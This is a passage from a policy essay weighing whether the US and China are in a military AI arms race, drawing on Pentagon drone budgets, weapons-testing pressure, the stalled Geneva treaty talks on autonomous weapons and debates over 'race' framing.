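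They also differ on a ban. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he understands the wish for a total ban on autonomous weapons but considers it "just not realistic," since no major military power supports one. That is a judgment about politics, and it leaves Haner and Garcia's moral case alone. He would rather pursue limits that militaries might accept:

- Humans keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons.
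- States ban autonomous weapons that target people, while allowing those that target objects such as radars, tanks and ships.
- Rivals agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other in peacetime, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for their navies in the Incidents at Sea agreement.
- Militaries build in "human circuit breakers," so that a malfunctioning system can do only so much damage before a person has to approve its continuing.

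The second proposal covers much of what worried Haner and Garcia. Scharre argues that heavy jamming may prevent an operator from authorizing a drone's attack on a radar, while people move slowly enough for an operator to stay involved. He adds that a soldier can climb out of a tank and run, but "you can't stop being a person." Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, whose original wording barred supervised ones from selecting people as targets. He concedes that the war in Ukraine weakens his argument, since jamming at the front also cuts off operators from drones that hunt individual soldiers.

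### A contest of adoption

In his recent work, Scharre describes the competition as a contest over who puts AI to use first. He told 80,000 Hours that American AI companies may be six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but that the US military is five or perhaps ten years behind the companies, so their lead "means nothing." Scharre (2026) developed the point in *Losing the War of the Future*, where he wrote of a "supposed 'AI race'" and put the United States and China at essentially the same technological level. He argued that Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier and then fell behind Japan and the United States, partly because it gave naval aviation to the air force instead of the navy.

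A critique in Lawfare supports part of this. It points out that AI knowledge leaks, so racing ahead often speeds up competitors, and that a race implies a finish line, which military AI lacks. The second objection works better against "race" than against "arms race," since past arms races had no finish line either.

Scharre's descriptions of AI rivalry have become more competitive, and so has his policy advice. He wants Washington to ban sales of advanced AI chips to China again, tighten controls on chip-making equipment, and punish Chinese companies that copy the abilities of American models. Roff feared that the military framing would encourage measures like these, but Scharre supports them even though he rejects that framing. He even writes that good policy would give the United States a small lead in "a constant race."

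A contest over who adopts first also gives each side a reason to skip tests, as Scharre himself warned in 2021. In the CNAS article, he answers that bureaucracy, purchasing rules and military culture slow the Pentagon down, not ethics policies, so it could move faster without testing less. This is consistent with the F-35's history, but it requires officials to cut the right delays. In *Losing the War of the Future*, Scharre welcomed a monthly Pentagon board with the power to waive restrictions that are not in law and might impede AI adoption. Those restrictions could presumably include some testing requirements.

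## What spending, testing and diplomacy show so far

Haner and Garcia argued that great powers are racing to build autonomous weapons. If so, their spending on these weapons should keep rising. On Scharre's account, we would expect AI to be a small item in military budgets that grow at ordinary rates. The American budget matched his description in 2020, but the Pentagon's latest request does not.

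### The 2027 budget request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for about $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, 42 percent more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Most of the $75 billion requested for drones was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office set up in late 2025 to develop and buy autonomous systems. Its budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much.

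DAWG would receive only about 3.6 percent of the request. But Wallace's test is about growth, and the extra $54.4 billion alone would raise total military spending by more than 5 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) also lists $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal," which would take the increase past 8 percent if it is all new money. The AI research budget that Scharre cited for 2020 was too small to raise total military spending by even 1 percent. DAWG's request is three times the highest amount Haner and Garcia expected the whole world to spend on military AI and autonomous weapons by 2025.

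These comparisons exaggerate the growth in autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that DAWG's money would cover "all unmanned efforts," including maintenance and training, and would bring them under coordinated oversight for the first time. So some of the increase probably pays for things that other offices used to buy. DAWG would also have up to five years to spend the money, or about $11 billion a year if it took all five. Many drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person flies them remotely or they are unarmed.

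Congress may never provide most of the money. Only $1 billion of DAWG's request is in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The other $53.6 billion is part of $350 billion in defense spending that Republicans would have to pass in a separate bill through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority.

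By late November, the $350 billion military bill looked unlikely to pass. President Trump urged Senate Republicans on November 12 to pass it before Democrats take control of Congress in January. But House Republicans had offered only $60 billion for defense in July, and the Senate had not voted on a budget resolution before the midterm elections, according to Mesa's *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (2026). On November 18, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said it was unclear whether his party had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion was "not going to happen," according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

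DAWG will probably grow anyway. House appropriators approved the $1 billion in the regular budget, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposes an additional $3 billion to move more of the drone work out of one-time funding. If the Senate's money is added to the $1 billion, DAWG would get $4 billion. That is almost 18 times its 2026 budget, but only about 7 percent of what the Pentagon requested and less than 0.5 percent of military spending.

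### Wallace's test in 2026

Because Wallace measured total military spending, the result of his test for the United States depends heavily on the reconciliation bill. The Congressional Research Service puts the 2026 budget at $1.01 trillion and the 2027 request at $1.45 trillion, slightly different totals from those in the press. Its figures imply the following growth, before inflation:

| What Congress passes | Pentagon budget for 2027 | Increase over 2026 |
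|---|---|---|
| The regular budget as requested | $1.10 trillion | 9 percent |
| The regular budget plus the House's $60 billion | $1.16 trillion | 15 percent |
| The full request | $1.45 trillion | 44 percent |

The regular budget alone would fall short of Wallace's 10 percent threshold, and the full request would far exceed it. Wallace fitted a smooth curve to spending over time, though, so one year should not determine whether the United States meets the threshold. Breaking Defense noted that 2027 could be a one-year surge, but the 2026 budget was already high. Congress had added about $152 billion for defense in 2025, and the Pentagon assigned most of it to weapons programs in fiscal 2026. The curve would also reflect that earlier increase, so the United States may be closer to the threshold than a 9 percent rise suggests.

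China announced defense budget increases of 7.2 percent for each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, above Wallace's norm but below his threshold. Multiplying the two countries' growth rates, as Wallace did, gives about 65 if the United States passes only its regular budget, compared with 100 for two rivals each growing at exactly 10 percent. The full American request would push the score above 300, but the United States would account for almost all of the abnormal growth.

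The ChinaPower Project's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* (2015) warns that China's official budget omits some military spending. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites an estimate by the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington defense consultancy, that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. China first moved ahead in 2022, by about $3 billion. The United States still spends far more on defense overall, but much of its budget goes to running the forces it already has.

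The consultancy's estimate supports the idea of a Chinese buildup better than the idea of a race. ChinaTechNews' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026) quotes the consultancy's report as finding that "US spending slowed while PLA spending accelerated," referring to China's armed forces. For Wallace, an arms race required rivals to surge at the same time. The American surge came later and could be a delayed response. The Pentagon was watching China's buildup and called it "historic" in its December 2025 report on China, according to Noury's *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (2025).

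Much of the American growth has other causes, however. The military used up many of its munitions in its war with Iran, and the 2027 request includes $47 billion to produce more. In June the White House separately requested more money for that war, reportedly $67 billion. The House's budget blueprint, which contains the $60 billion, was also partly meant to fund the war, according to *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars* (McDaniel, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China first among four adversaries, but it also cites thin munitions stocks and years of budgets that failed to keep up with inflation.

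Even DAWG is only partly a response to China. Its predecessor, Replicator, was supposed to supply thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific, which suggests that planners had China in mind. But Task & Purpose links the current urgency to other countries' wars. Ukraine and Israel have used drones to attack from behind enemy lines, and Iran has shown that cheap drones can destroy expensive radars. US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, also wants DAWG's help against drug traffickers. The Pentagon would therefore have reason to buy many of these drones even if China bought none.

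The case for a race is therefore stronger than when Scharre wrote, but it rests mostly on a Pentagon budget request that Congress seems unlikely to grant. The spending the Pentagon wants no longer fits his argument that AI is too small to matter, though China's official figures still support his argument that the rivals' budgets aren't surging together.

### Testing under pressure

Scharre and Garcia both expect fear of falling behind to make militaries test less. The clearest sign of this comes from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom Arbel and Tokson quote in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). Hegseth said that military AI would be a race and that therefore "speed wins." He also wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where alignment means that an AI system does what people want.

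Hegseth's statement is better evidence than Scharre's Osprey example because he explicitly cites the competition as a reason to accept more risk from the technology. But it is a statement of priorities and does not show that any weapon entered service with less testing than it would otherwise have had.

Hegseth had also shrunk the Pentagon's operational test office, which independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In a May 2025 memo he reduced it to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. That probably weakened test and evaluation. But he said the cut would remove duplicated work and save money. As with the Osprey, checks can weaken for ordinary bureaucratic reasons like these, so the cut is poor evidence that fear of China was the cause.

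DAWG does some testing itself. Jules Hurst, then performing the duties of the Pentagon's comptroller, said its staff were working with companies to try out different systems and the software that coordinates them, and giving "live feedback." Lieutenant General Steven Whitney added that the military would buy improved versions in steps, without committing permanently to one design. Buying in small batches could expose faults before the military depends on a system. It could also put immature versions into soldiers' hands sooner, and feedback to a developer does not replace an independent test.

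Two Senate committees have resisted some of the hurry. The Appropriations Committee warned the Pentagon against signing multiyear contracts for programs with immature designs or unproven production capacity. The Armed Services Committee proposed limiting DAWG's funds and Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon delivers reports that earlier laws required. The second measure is more about oversight than safety, but either could slow a program that its managers wanted to rush.

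The Pentagon also remains slow to adopt new technology. In the same statement, Senate appropriators complained of its "lagging pace" in buying such technology and said it had been slow to apply the lessons of recent wars. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the government had committed only half of the law's defense money to contracts and other obligations. These delays support Scharre's recent view that the American military's problem is adoption, but they don't show that the testing is thorough, since a slow program can still skip tests.

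War may put more pressure on these checks than peacetime rivalry does. Arbel and Tokson write that Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission, and they see this as a preview of armies putting effectiveness ahead of human judgment. But armies at war have urgent reasons to automate, including jamming, so their behavior is weak evidence of what the United States and China would do in peacetime.

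### Limits on autonomous weapons

In November 2026, governments discussed the kind of treaty Haner and Garcia wanted and the narrower kind of limit Scharre considered more realistic, but neither effort produced a clear rule.

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This appears broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the account comes from Bessent, who cited no agreed text and described the terms in two different ways.

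According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." Taken literally, the first statement might rule out even the Navy's Phalanx guns. The second would allow a general to approve an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines.

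Bessent did not define "major" or "involved," so an operator might count as involved even if he can only call off an attack, not approve it. He also described no way for either country to check the other's compliance. As he described it, the understanding might not prevent any of DAWG's weapons purchases. It might still keep machines from starting a war by themselves, but it would do little to slow the fighting afterward, and Scharre worries about the speed of that fighting.

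Treaty talks in Geneva that same week went worse. The 128 member states of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, met there for a review conference. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The conference works by consensus, so a single government can stop a decision. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and, at the end, refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

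The member states instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument," without settling what it would contain or whether it would be legally binding. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called this "an empty agreement" that would prolong the talks for years. The agreement keeps the subject on the agenda, but any state that objected this time can object again.

Most governments want more than this. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Haner and Garcia counted at least 28 in favor of a ban in 2019, but the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because a binding instrument could regulate autonomous weapons without banning them all. In November 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 to back work toward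 such an instrument, with the United States and Russia voting against.

So far Scharre has been right about the politics. Haner and Garcia were right that many countries would support new rules, but that support does not help much when the countries that object are building the weapons. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for antipersonnel landmines in 1997, but the military powers would probably stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did then.

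The deadlock over a treaty does not prove there is an arms race, either. A government might reject a treaty because it fears a rival will cheat, but it might also do so simply because it finds the weapons useful. Russia, for instance, has a reason to want them for its war in Ukraine, regardless of what the United States and China build.

### Whether race talk feeds the race

Law professors Arbel and Tokson give the fullest recent version of Roff's argument that the arms-race framing adds to the danger. They call the race metaphor a "hyperstition," a belief that comes true because people act on it. They argue that the metaphor creates a security dilemma because each new round of investment seems to confirm that the race was real.

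Arbel and Tokson's evidence consists mostly of American officials and lobbyists citing an AI race to argue for lighter regulation. The White House's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race" and calls for cutting red tape. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. But an administration that dislikes regulation would probably have cut it anyway. Arbel and Tokson partly concede this when they write that a race may create real pressure on AI companies or may merely give them "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. If the race is only an alibi, the companies would have neglected safety without it.

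The evidence also leaves out China. The self-fulfilling part of the argument requires Chinese officials to hear American talk of a race, or see the policies it produces, and respond by building more. Arbel and Tokson describe how this could happen but give no example of a Chinese program that began this way. They also don't separate the effect of the talk from the effect of the spending. The Pentagon's request for $54.6 billion for drones gives Chinese planners reason to worry, whatever American officials call the competition.

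Appeals to the AI race also fail fairly often. Lobbyists told Congress that a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was important in the race against China, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Hegseth, who believes that speed wins, has not yet secured the $350 billion either. These failures suggest that Congress doesn't simply do whatever people demand in the name of the race. They don't refute the argument, because a phrase can influence policy without winning every vote.

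Arbel and Tokson go too far when they say that international agreements on military AI are inconceivable if the only question is who finishes first. Trump and Xi reached their understanding in the same week that Washington moved to tighten restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent insisted in the same interview that American AI companies must keep their lead, but said the competition would not affect the agreement on human involvement. The terms were so vague that neither side had to give up much to agree.
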